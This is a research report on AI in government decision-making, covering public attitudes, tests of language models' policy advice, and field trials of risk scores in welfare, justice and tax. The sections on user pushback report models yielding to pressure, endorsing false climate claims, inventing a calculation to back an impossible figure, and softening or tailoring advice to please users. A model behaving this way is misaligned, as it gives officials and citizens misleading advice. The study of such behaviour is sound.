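None of these trials measured whether groups made better decisions about inequality or the environment. The closest evidence comes from the virtual citizens' assembly, where support for raising the minimum wage rose from 77% to 85% and support for reaching net-zero emissions rose from 75% to 80%. Both shifts were statistically marginal, and the analysis was exploratory. The goals were also broad and did not specify how high the wage should be or who would pay for cutting emissions.

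The assembly also lacked the expert testimony and fact-finding that citizens' assemblies ordinarily include. Tessler and colleagues state that the Habermas Machine cannot check facts, and that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), by contrast, credits it with assessing arguments and identifying fallacies.

In the simulated fishing lake, five people who all endorsed an unsustainable catch would have a perfect agreement score of 100, and the stock would still shrink. Environmental decisions also affect people who take no part in them, such as residents downstream or those not yet born, and the agreement score leaves them out.

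Agreement may still help a group carry out a good policy once it has found one, since people are more likely to keep to a limit they accept. Researchers could test this by having groups play the common-pool game with and without a mediator, then comparing how long the pool lasts, how much players take home and how equally they share it. Until someone runs such a test, a high approval rating is evidence only that people like a statement.

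### Support for advice and for delegation

Surveys find much more support for AI that informs decisions than for AI that makes them. The clearest comparison between countries is Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, which used surveys from November 2024 with 990 respondents in the UK and 2,117 in Japan. They rated two uses of AI from 1, no support at all, to 5, complete support:

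| Use of AI | UK average | Japan average |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting parliamentarians "to take better decisions" | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians" | 1.40 | 2.21 |

Even advice scored below the midpoint of 3 in both countries. Almost half of UK respondents gave it no support, and nearly four in five gave none to delegation. The wording probably widened the gap between support for advice and support for delegation, because the advice question is worded as if decisions would improve and only the delegation question mentions robots. But respondents in both countries were asked the same two questions, so wording alone does not explain why the gap was so much larger in the UK.

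People who trusted their government were more open to AI advice. In the UK, support was about 0.6 points higher on the five-point scale at the highest level of trust than at the lowest, or 0.3 points higher after accounting for attitudes to AI in general. Trust had no clear link with support for delegation in the UK, but in Japan people with more trust were more supportive of both advice and delegation. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* also reports that most people are sceptical of government AI, and that optimism about it is more closely related to trust across individuals than across countries.

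This may seem to conflict with the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, in which 58% of people trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. But the least trusting respondents in the UK and Japan were not the keenest on AI in government, as we would expect if distrust of politicians made people want it. One explanation is that people who distrust their government also distrust what it would do with AI, whatever they think of the chatbots they use.

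In a later round of the same project, with 1,103 people in 69 countries, the answers depended heavily on the question. Two-thirds of the participants were under 35, and Collective Intelligence Project researchers warn that the sample is not nationally representative.

| Role for AI | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Helps people understand the issues while they decide | 49.7% |
| Finds common ground whenever that might be useful | 38.0% |
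| Could make better decisions than elected representatives | 36.6% |
| Represents the respondent's arguments | 26.6% |
| Finds common ground that becomes the basis for new policy | 13.5% |
| Attends a meeting in the respondent's place | 9.5% |
| Makes community decisions on the respondent's behalf | 3.7% |

Support for finding common ground fell by nearly two-thirds when the result would become the basis for policy. Although more than a third of participants thought that AI could decide better than their representatives, hardly any wanted it to decide community matters for them. Few also wanted another person to decide on their behalf (8.4%). Many seem to share Estlund's distinction between knowing best and having the right to rule.

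Older polls that found high support for replacing politicians with AI were about partial replacement. In a 2021 survey, 51% of Europeans favoured giving some parliamentary seats to an AI with access to voters' data, according to NBC Washington. Two years earlier, the research centre behind that survey had found that a quarter of Europeans would prefer AI to politicians for policy decisions (World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019)). *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which more than 60% approved of a system that gave AI 25% of the weight in decisions and politicians 75%.

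Few people have voted in line with such views. The same paper describes an "AI mayor" who stood for election in Tama, a Tokyo suburb of about 150,000 people. Support fell from one election to the next, and in 2022 the candidate received 516 votes.

Attitudes to AI also affect who joins a deliberation. In the Global Dialogues survey, 77.2% said a personalised AI report on how a community decision would affect their household would make them more likely to take part. But *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If sceptics stay away, any common ground reached through AI mediation will be among the people who object to it least.

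## Tests of the policy advice that language models give

More people accept AI as an adviser to government than as a decision-maker, so the quality of its advice matters. Suppose a councillor asks a chatbot whether a carbon tax would cut emissions. The chatbot could get the tax's effect wrong, get it right but leave out who would pay, or give a good answer and then abandon it when the councillor replies that taxes never work. Researchers test accuracy, balance and resistance to pressure separately, because a model that does well on one can do badly on another.

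### Climate facts and policy effects

UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, and University College London (UCL) presented *Can We Trust AI on Climate?* at the COP31 climate conference in Turkey on 16 November 2026. The researchers used nine datasets, 656 policy questions and up to 33 leading models, according to Das (2026), in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*. The scores below come from Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026):

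| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Textbook-style climate questions | 88–96% (best models) |
| Does this evidence support or contradict a claim? | 71–77% (best models) |
| Do two policies together achieve more, less or the same as their separate effects? | 33.8% (average of the models) |

The last row compares an average with the scores of the best models, so the drop looks larger in the table than it is. Still, guessing would score 33.3% on that task.

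Policies often overlap. If a carbon price alone would cut emissions by 10 units and a coal tax alone by 8, the two might cut only 13 together, because both close the same power stations. Electric cars and clean electricity reinforce each other, since an electric car cuts emissions more when its power is clean. The researchers took the correct answers from En-ROADS, a simulator of the world's energy and climate (Kitson, 2026, *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*).

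The models did relatively well on the effects of single policies, so they seem able to describe what a carbon price does but not to work out how it overlaps with a coal tax. This is a serious weakness in a policy adviser, because any national climate plan combines many measures. *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026) reports that climate scientists judged the models' open-ended explanations comparable to PhD-level work. The weakness is therefore hard to notice, since an official who reads such an explanation has little reason to suspect that the same model's answers about combinations of policies are guesses.

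Accuracy also varied with language. Models averaged 88.6% in English and about the same in Spanish, French and Portuguese, but 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili. The error rate in Swahili was nearly twice that in English.

### When the user disagrees

*FIGS* (2026) briefly reviews earlier research on sycophancy in language models. Perez and colleagues showed in 2023 that models can adopt the views their users state. In 2024, Sharma and colleagues linked this to training, in which the people and software that judge a model's answers tend to reward agreement.

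The UNESCO and UCL researchers tested whether 15 models would abandon correct answers about climate when challenged. They began with simple disagreement, then claimed expertise and finally presented made-up evidence. Every model gave way, and accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. Some ended up endorsing the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

Roughly 80% of the answers that changed, not 80% of all answers, did so at the first sign of disagreement. If a model started with 90 correct answers out of 100 and lost 33 of them, about 26 would change at the first objection and 7 under heavier pressure, leaving 57 correct. That is a poor result for questions of established fact, but it is less dramatic than Heath's statement that every model "gave up on providing correct answers".

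An earlier benchmark shows how much depends on the kind of pressure. Lechtenbörger, Pataranutaporn and Maes, in *EcoEval*, which they presented at a 2025 workshop, asked models for climate figures such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. In some tests the question itself contained a wrong number, and in others the user objected after the model had answered:

| What the user said | Answers that moved towards the user |
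|---|---|
| Stated half the correct number, with the sign reversed | 11% |
| Stated half the correct number | 32% |
| Stated twice the correct number | 19% |
| Replied "I don't think that is true" | 8% |
| Replied that they had read a number twice as large | 23% |

Models mostly resisted absurd numbers and unsupported denials, but they were more likely to accept specific, plausible errors of the kind a well-informed official or a lobbyist would introduce.

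Individual models varied widely around the averages. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted false information well, while Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 nano adopted it more than half the time. In one conversation, Llama 4 Scout correctly said that oceans had absorbed about 93% of the planet's extra heat. When the user suggested 180%, which is impossible, it made up a calculation to justify the figure. One weakness of the scoring is that GPT-4.1-mini, which judged the answers, was itself among the most sycophantic models in the test.

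The UNESCO and UCL researchers challenged only correct answers, so a model that never changed its answers would have scored perfectly. But a useful adviser also has to accept corrections when users are right. SycoBench-600, a 2026 benchmark that *FIGS* describes, therefore measures how selectively models accept corrections as well as how often they give in.

*FIGS* distinguishes acknowledging a user's concern from endorsing an unsupported claim. A chatbot can recognise that a farmer is worried about fuel costs without agreeing that the climate is stable. But *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined replies to false claims in five languages, including English and Yoruba, and found that models obscured their disagreement with affirmative and indirect phrases. A minister who skims such a polite reply could mistake it for support.

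Resistance to pressure may also depend on language. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tested three models and found that the language of the prompt changed the stance of their answers. Claude responded neutrally to 328 of 353 prompts in English and 301 of 353 in Chinese. The paper suggests that newer safeguards against sycophancy work better in English and other languages with plenty of training text. Speakers of languages with less training text may therefore get both less accurate answers and weaker safeguards.

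### Advice that depends on who asks

A user can change a model's advice just by saying who they are. Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026), in *Greener Than Humans?*, added a line such as "I am a CFO" to questions about the environment and found that models shifted towards the views such a person might hold. Chatbots can also get this information from stored settings or earlier conversations, so users may not know that they have supplied it.

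*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) compared ChatGPT's answers for users whose politics it could infer. When asked for ideas to improve the world, ChatGPT put climate change high on the list for some Democrats and for users with no stated politics. In one set of answers for Republicans, it recommended church programmes and stronger border security instead.

Some adjustment of advice to the user is reasonable, because people with different values want different things from policy. It becomes a problem when two council members ask privately, receive different priorities, and each mistake the answer for neutral expertise. This resembles Egorov and Sonin's model, in which tailored advice makes people's factual beliefs diverge, though advice can differ in its priorities without differing in its facts.

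### Which solutions the models mention

An adviser can also influence a decision by leaving things out. Hamish van der Ven and colleagues at the University of British Columbia tested this with 14 questions about each of nine environmental problems, including climate change, water scarcity and the decline of fisheries. Three researchers separately put every question to four chatbots and collected 1,512 answers in total. They coded the answers for bias and counted key words, according to Anthropocene's *How AI narrows our vision of climate solutions* (2025).

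The chatbots mostly proposed small changes, such as public education and wider use of green technology. They blamed governments far more often than businesses or financial organisations and rarely mentioned investors. In UBC Magazine's *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?*, van der Ven writes that the term "environmental justice" was missing from nearly all the answers. The chatbots often noted the vulnerability of Indigenous peoples but seldom that of women or Black communities.

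Whether this amounts to bias depends on what a balanced answer would contain. Van der Ven says overwhelming evidence shows that public awareness campaigns don't work. If he is right, recommending them is an error of fact. Leaving out proposals to end economic growth is different, because people disagree about whether such proposals are desirable. Comparing the models' advice with a fixed reference, such as the measures a varied panel of experts lists for the same problem, would help separate omissions from disagreements.

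The chatbots were also old (ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude Instant and Claude 2), and the newer two were as biased as the older two. Kunkel and colleagues tested 31 models from the US, Europe and China, but this is only a partial update because they measured attitudes and recommended behaviour instead of asking who causes environmental problems. They gave the models 17 questions from a German survey of 2,552 people, including whether respondents are concerned about the conditions we are leaving to future generations.

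On the survey's scales, 19 of the 31 models scored above the average German on both environmental feeling and environmental thinking, and only four scored below on both. Neither a model's size nor its country of origin made a clear difference. The tendency to score higher was modest, however, since 22 models fell within the range that covers about two-thirds of Germans.

Although their attitude scores showed strong concern, most models valued the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at between €50 and €200, while the German Environment Agency puts it at €300. Discounting may explain part of the gap, because the agency assumes a time preference rate of 1% a year, and a higher rate would produce a lower figure. Even so, someone who saw only the attitude scores would probably expect these models to recommend a higher carbon price than the agency does.

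Other results also show no simple bias for or against green policies. When Lechtenbörger and colleagues asked models to design a climate policy by setting 16 values in En-ROADS, without giving them a goal, most of the choices would have reduced warming. The exceptions included taxes on bioenergy and nuclear power. The researchers also cite Tamang and Zheng, who found that models overestimate climate damage relative to the UN climate panel's projections.

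*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), a study of how models narrow the range of topics in their answers, gives a newer example of the preference for mainstream solutions. When asked to name the best concrete action on climate in one sentence, a model recommended renewable energy, efficiency, carbon pricing and green infrastructure. A single short answer is weak evidence, but it contains the same mix of technology and conventional policy that van der Ven described.

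### Social budgets and redistribution

In 2024, David Rozado gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 conversational language models and found that those with the usual training to follow instructions tended to lean left. One might expect such models to favour redistribution.

In April 2026, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán tested this more directly in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*. They told GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to act as public policy experts and divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among 12 areas containing 72 budget lines. Each model did this six times per country. All four were well behind the best models of late 2026.

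The researchers compared the results with typical European spending and concluded that the models badly underfund pensions and overfund housing. The last column of this table adds what each area would receive if a model simply gave every budget line the same amount:

| Area | Typical European share | Average of the models | Equal amount per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 40–45% | 14–15% | 7% |
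| Health | 25–30% | 19% | 15% |
| Children and family | 8–10% | 6% | 8% |
| Employment | 5–6% | 11% | 10% |
| Housing | 1–3% | 8–9% | 10% |

In all five areas, the models' average is closer to the equal split than to real spending. Pensions had only five lines and housing had seven, so the layout of the list may explain much of what looks like a policy preference. The European shares also leave almost nothing for education, justice or the environment, which the models had to fund from the same total. The prompts mentioned housing shortages in both countries, which may also have led the models to allocate more to housing.

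Existing budgets are not necessarily right either. Someone who thinks Spain spends too little on housing would welcome the models' proposal. But governments have promised pensions to people who have already paid for them, and a proposal to cut pensions' share of the budget by two-thirds should at least come with an explanation of what would happen to those promises.

The differences between models are easier to interpret, because all four were given the same list. In Spain, Claude gave pensions 25.6% and GPT-4o gave them 7.9%. DeepSeek's share for health ranged from 7% to 24% across six identical requests. An official who asked once would not know that another model, or the same model asked again, might propose something quite different.

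When models divide goods among individuals, they do not seem especially egalitarian. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) asked people and models to choose between more and less equal allocations. In one problem, people's most common choice, at 32.6%, was the allocation that left everyone equal. GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did. The models preferred efficient allocations, even after the researchers increased the inequality. A model's left-leaning score on a questionnaire is therefore a poor guide to how it will divide goods.

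### Why multiple-choice tests can mislead

Multiple-choice questions are quick to score and easy to compare with surveys of people, but the format can affect the answer. Kunkel and colleagues excluded three small models because their choices depended on the order of the options.

The format of a question also affects how much sycophancy a test finds. Besides their questions about numbers, Lechtenbörger and colleagues asked eight models 20 simple questions with two possible answers. Adding the user's wrong belief lowered average accuracy only from 97% to 96%, and two models improved. A benchmark of such questions would have missed most of the sycophancy that appeared when users suggested plausible numbers.

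A fixed list of options can also force a model to take a position that it would avoid in conversation. Neutral responses dominated in the study of language and sycophancy, where models could decline to take sides. But some policy tasks have no neutral answer. Money spent on housing cannot also go to pensions, so a lean that stays hidden in conversation may appear in a budget. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) addresses this problem by comparing the general preferences that models state with their choices in concrete situations involving risk, fairness and reciprocity.

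Even a realistic test of a model does not show how people respond to its advice. In a 2024 study that Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán describe, Fisher and colleagues had people divide a budget among four areas of government before and after talking to a liberal, conservative or neutral model. The participants moved towards the model's bias, even when it conflicted with their original preferences. Knowing more about AI reduced the effect but did not remove it. By contrast, players in the bargaining game often ignored AI advice.

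### What instructions and sources can correct

The simplest remedy for sycophancy is to give the model an instruction. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tests four such instructions in six languages. Some tell the model to resist pressure, for example by putting accuracy above agreement and keeping its position when it believes it is correct. Others try to improve its reasoning. *Pushback in a Haystack* reports that a change made when the model answers, without retraining it, meaningfully reduced sycophantic phrasing across languages.

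Telling a model to keep its answer when challenged helps only if the answer is right. The models did no better than chance on combinations of climate policies, so there the instruction would make them keep their guesses. For those questions, it would be better to connect the model to the En-ROADS simulator and have it run both policies, though the answer would then depend on the simulator's assumptions.

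Retrieval, in which a model looks up documents before it answers, should correct many errors of fact. Lechtenbörger and colleagues switched off such tools to make their comparison fair, so their results describe models answering from memory. A model that had just retrieved the official carbon dioxide figure would have a stronger basis for rejecting a user's number. It would still need to give the source more weight than the user's claim, and a user could supply a false source, like the made-up evidence in the UNESCO and UCL test.

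Balance is harder to correct this way. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán suggest correcting bias by giving models real spending figures, which would probably bring the models' budgets closer to existing ones. But van der Ven complains that chatbots already stay too close to existing policy, and by that standard the figures would strengthen the bias.

Officials can instead ask a model to cover specific points, such as who pays, which businesses and investors are involved, and what the main opponents propose. This fills only the gaps they have thought of. Comparing several models' answers can reveal other gaps, though not those that all the models share.

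### Time saved and better decisions

Language models are useful for some of the reading that policy staff do. Among the studies Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán review, Cox and colleagues found in 2024 that models' summaries were comparable to experts' in roughly 80% of cases. Le Mens and Gallego found in 2025 that the average of several models' ratings of the ideology of political texts had a correlation of about 0.90 with expert ratings.

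Suppose an official has 50 reports to summarise and needs an hour for each. If a model drafts the summaries and she spends 15 minutes checking each one, the work takes 12.5 hours instead of 50. If she skips the checks, she saves almost all 50 hours, but at Cox's rate about ten summaries will fall short of expert standard, and she will not know which. The time saved therefore depends on how much error she accepts, and a trial that reports only hours cannot show whether that error was too high.

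A faster summary does not necessarily lead to a better policy. The official might use the 37.5 hours to talk to people the policy affects, or she might receive 150 more reports. If every department uses the same model, they may all miss the same options. Cox and colleagues found that the models' summaries reproduced dominant ways of discussing a subject, which makes this more likely.

To measure how a model affects decisions, researchers could give officials the same policy problems with and without its help, and have experts score the recommendations without knowing which ones involved the model. Some problems should have a known outcome, so that judgments of accuracy don't depend only on the experts' opinions. Some officials should start with a false belief about the policy. If they finish more confident in that belief after using the model, it has made their advice worse, even if they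 wrote it faster.

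## Field trials of decision support in welfare, tax and justice

Several governments have compared officials' decisions with and without a decision-support system. Most of the systems they tested are simpler than language models and turn records about a person into a score, such as an estimate of the risk that a child will come to harm.

### Child protection in Colorado

Child-protection agencies in the United States handle about four million reports of suspected abuse or neglect a year and cannot visit every family. An unnecessary investigation can be traumatic, while a missed case can leave a child in danger. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested whether a risk score helps workers choose which families to investigate. Their trial covered 4,681 children in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022.

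The score runs from 1 to 20 and predicts whether the agency will place a child in foster care within two years. The chance is below 0.5% for a score of 1 and 48% for a score of 20. The model relies mostly on the family's past contact with the agency. It does not use race or the new allegation.

Teams of about five workers discussed each report and decided whether to send an investigator. For randomly chosen households, the team could also see the score. A household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. Workers could ignore the score, but consulted it in at least 73% of decisions where it was available.

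Children whose teams had access to the score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An earlier draft put the fall at 29%, so the size of the estimate depends on the analysis. The overall rate of investigation did not change, so the teams chose better which cases to investigate. Hospital records are a good measure because they do not depend on what the agency finds.

Injuries fell even though the teams investigated high-scoring children no more often than before. An analysis of the teams' notes suggests that seeing the score led them to focus on information it left out, such as who lived in the home and what had recently changed. This explanation is less certain than the fall in injuries. Grimon and Mills estimate that the algorithm alone would have done worse than the teams using its score, but they could not test this directly because legal and practical constraints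 ruled out letting the algorithm decide.

Foster care is a proxy target, something measurable that the system predicts in place of what matters, which is harm to the child. If an agency has removed children from some groups too readily, a score trained on its records could repeat the mistake. In the trial, access to the score roughly halved the gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income, although the reductions were not statistically significant. Teams with the score also investigated low-scoring Black children much less often than teams without it, and at about the same rate as other low-scoring children. Only about 170 children in the trial were Black, so this result needs to be replicated elsewhere.

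### Do the child-protection results hold elsewhere?

A second trial also found a benefit, but officials used the score differently. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) studied 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. For randomly chosen cases, the supervisors received a risk score with the usual records. In these cases, children with the highest predicted risk received more services and foster-care placements, while little changed for the others.

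Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps. But such reports are a weaker measure than hospital visits. A child in foster care no longer lives with the parents a teacher might have reported, so the placements themselves could explain some of the fall.

The effect may also fade. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western US where a software quirk let workers display the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. They compared how morning and afternoon decisions changed once the score became available, using about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023. Morning teams investigated slightly fewer low-risk families and chose the less intrusive kind of investigation more often. Decisions about high-risk families did not change.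 Most of the effect came in the early months.

This result is useful because Vaithianathan led the development of the Colorado tool and had no obvious reason to play down its influence. It also suggests that a trial of 14 or 17 months might overstate a score's effect after several years.

Other evidence on poorer families is less reassuring than the two trials. Haim and Vaithianathan describe Eiermann's 2024 analysis of 121 US counties, which found no clear reduction in later maltreatment assessments. Gaps between racial groups narrowed, but interventions in low-income families may have increased. The scores in that analysis guided decisions during an investigation, while the Colorado teams used theirs to decide whether to start one.

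### Bail decisions in Wisconsin

Shortly after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a set of scores that predict whether the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. It uses criminal history, the current charge and age, but not race or gender. A separate formula combines the scores with local policy to recommend a decision.

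*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed the first year of a trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County. Court staff gave the judge the PSA's scores and recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit. The judge released people without cash bail in 705 of 948 cases with the PSA and 705 of 943 without it, about three-quarters either way. There were signs that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men. It had no substantial effect on racial differences.

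A stable release rate does not show whether the judge released the right people. To assess that, researchers need to know how people would behave without bail, which they cannot observe for anyone who had to pay it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) developed a method that avoids this problem in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

Suppose that 700 of the 1,000 people in each group would stay out of trouble if the judge released them without bail. The judge releases 560 of them with the PSA and 550 without it, and so imposes unnecessary bail on 140 people in the first group and 150 in the second. Researchers don't know the true number is 700, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups on average, so it cancels out when they subtract one count from the other. They can calculate the difference of 10 from the 560 and the 550, which they can observe.

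This method showed no significant improvement in the accuracy of the judge's decisions across the 1,891 cases. The judge did agree with the PSA somewhat more often after seeing its recommendations, matching 75% of them compared with 70% without seeing them.

Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that following every PSA recommendation would probably have led to more unnecessary cash bail, especially for non-white arrestees. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. Llama 3, an older language model given the same information, was also harsher than the judge. These comparisons cover only one judge and about 40% of the trial's cases.

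*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results for the whole trial, which ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, with two years of follow-up. It found that court officials responded to the scores. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% were released without cash bail when officials saw the PSA, compared with 58% when they did not. People with low scores tended to get more lenient decisions when officials saw the PSA, which helps explain why the overall rate had barely moved in the first year.

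Even so, 28% of people in the PSA group committed a new crime before their case ended, compared with 27% in the other group. The groups also did not differ significantly in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons. The scores were poor at separating risky people from safe ones, and bail itself changed few people's behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would avoid misconduct if they had to pay bail but not if they were released on a promise. The rest would behave the same in either case, so even a perfect score could have prevented little crime. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, likewise finds that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

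### Inspectors and algorithms in Senegal

Senegal's tax authority gave an algorithm more power than algorithms had in the Colorado and Wisconsin trials. For *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025) had inspectors choose half of the country's annual audits and a transparent risk-scoring formula choose the other half.

The formula did worse. Inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits it had chosen, and those audits detected 47% less evasion. They were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption, although reducing corruption is often given as a reason to take discretion away from officials. An earlier version of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* reported an 89% shortfall in detected evasion, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

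Uncompleted audits alone probably don't explain the result. If inspectors completed at least half of the audits they had chosen themselves, a gap of 17 points would mean that their completion rate for the formula's audits was at most about a third lower. The shortfall was 47%, so the formula's completed audits must also have found less evasion on average.

Bachas and colleagues estimate that a machine-learning system would have raised detected evasion only moderately, so the formula's simplicity was not the main problem. They think the inspectors had useful expertise that the tax data did not contain, as one would expect from Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge. The main comparison is about money and corruption, and does not establish whether the formula shifted audits towards smaller or poorer businesses.

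A trial of Senegal's property tax had the opposite result. In *Discretion vs. Algorithms*, Knebelmann and Sarr (2023) randomly assigned neighbourhoods to methods of valuing homes that gave officials more or less discretion, then compared the registered values with market values from licensed assessors. Accuracy is also a matter of fairness here, because an owner whose home is undervalued pays less tax than a neighbour with a similar home.

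In the latest analysis, *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) attribute the officials' weaker performance to limited knowledge rather than collusion with owners. Taxpayers who owed the same amount did not mind whether an algorithm had made the decision.

The two results are compatible if officials know different things in the two jobs. An inspector may have heard which firms keep a second set of accounts, information that is hard to find in a database. An official who estimates house prices by walking down a street has no similar advantage, and a formula that uses each house's size and location may do better.

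### Cash aid in Togo and the cost of targeting errors

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Togo needed to send cash to poor people quickly but had no complete register of who was poor. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues helped identify them, as described in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022). They used satellite images to find the poorest areas, then estimated the poverty of people there from their mobile phone use, with a model trained on household surveys.

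The researchers compared the model's choices with survey data on who was actually poor. They did not randomise the method used to select recipients, so the study measures accuracy and not the effect of the money. The phone method missed fewer poor people than the geographic methods the government had considered. A full register of households would have missed fewer still, but Togo did not have one.

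An invented example shows what such an improvement can mean. Suppose that a programme can pay 100 of 1,000 households and that 200 of the 1,000 are poor:

| Method | Poor households paid | Poor households missed | Better-off households paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 20 | 180 | 80 |
| Households in the poorest villages | 40 | 160 | 60 |
| Lowest scores from a phone model | 60 | 140 | 40 |
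| Perfect information | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Using the phone model, the programme pays 50% more poor households than it does using the village method, but the number missed falls by only 12.5%. Both figures are correct, and a ministry could cite whichever suits it. Even with perfect information, 100 poor households would get no help, because the budget covers only 100 payments. If the government funded 200 payments, the village method would reach more poor households than the phone model does with 100, as long as more than 30% of the payments went to poor households.

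The phone model does better overall, but it misses poor households without phones, which may be among the poorest. Suppose there are 50 such households. If the village method reaches them at the same rate as other poor households, it pays 10 of them, while the phone model pays none. A government could correct this by reserving some payments for people whom local health workers or charities identify.

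### From a good prediction to a better outcome

Togo used its model to choose who would receive cash. A score is much less useful when nobody knows how to act on it. Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023, which used more than 40 pieces of information to give each pupil in grades 6 to 9 a risk score. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department gave schools no guidance on how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what the schools did in response.

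Juan Perdomo and colleagues evaluated the system in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), using nearly a decade of data. The state had not randomised access, so they compared pupils just above and just below the cut-offs for a higher risk label. They found that the system accurately ranked pupils by dropout risk. It may have raised graduation rates slightly, but they could not rule out that it had no effect. The news organisation The Markup reported in 2023 that false alarms were more common for Black and Hispanic pupils than for white pupils.

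Perdomo and colleagues argue that schools never needed individual scores. Dropping out was so concentrated in certain schools and districts that a rule based only on where pupils studied could target help just as efficiently. A state could, for example, fund extra tutors in the schools with the lowest graduation rates, which would avoid labelling any child as a likely dropout.

*Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites a 2017 experiment by Faria and colleagues in which an early warning system reduced chronic absence and course failure. According to the same review, such a system need not use machine learning, since a school could respond whenever a pupil's average grade falls below a set level. A trial that compares a complex score with no warning cannot show whether the complexity is worthwhile unless some schools use the simple rule.

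Officials must also change their decisions, and those changes must affect outcomes, so an effect can shrink quickly. In the Wisconsin bail trial, the judge's agreement with the PSA rose by about 5.6 percentage points, or 56 cases in every 1,000. If 5% of the people in those cases respond to bail, the PSA would change the behaviour of about three people in 1,000, which is too few for such a trial to detect. The number could be higher if the PSA happened to change decisions for people who respond to bail.

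Some forecasts are useful even when nobody can affect what they predict. A rain forecast, for example, lets people take an umbrella. To be useful in the same way, a dropout score must be paired with help that works, which the score itself does not provide.

The children at highest risk are not always those whom a visit would help most. For example, a visit might reduce one child's risk of injury from 40% to 38% and another's from 20% to 10%. Ranking the children by risk would put the first child ahead, although visiting the second would prevent five times as much harm. Grimon and Mills think that workers in their Colorado trial considered this difference between risk and benefit, which would explain how they reduced injuries without investigating more high-scoring children.

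### The case against predictive optimization

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that these difficulties are common to a whole class of systems. They define "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict individuals' futures and making decisions about them based on those predictions. They argue that the shared flaws cancel out the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that agencies and vendors claim for such systems, and that better technology cannot easily fix the flaws.

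One flaw is that a good prediction does not guarantee a good decision, as the bail trial showed. Another is that developers often predict a proxy because they cannot measure the outcome they care about. Wang and colleagues also argue that people's lives are hard to predict, and that those affected have little chance to contest a decision. A man who can prove that a conviction on his record belongs to someone else still cannot disprove a forecast that he will commit a crime next year.

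They conclude that such a system should be presumed illegitimate unless its developer can justify how it avoids these flaws. Narayanan, who co-wrote that paper, goes further in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025). He thinks an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. If he is right, an agency cannot establish that a system is fair by checking that its error rates are equal across groups. It has to examine how the organisation uses the system.

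The main reply is that the score should be compared with existing practice, which has many of the same flaws. Erin Dalton directs human services in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses a similar child-protection score. In NCJA's *Child welfare and AI debate mirrors criminal system's struggle*, she says that nobody should have to make 14,000 to 16,000 such decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information". Workers also predict the future when they decide that a child is safe at home, and families cannot easily contest that judgement either. Grimon and Mills calculate from California records that most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had been reported earlier without an investigation.

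The Colorado results support this reply. The score was imperfect and predicted a proxy, but children were injured less often when workers could see it. An agency that rejected the score for its flaws would have kept a system that worked less well. The comparison can also favour existing practice. In Senegal, inspectors chose better audits than the formula did.

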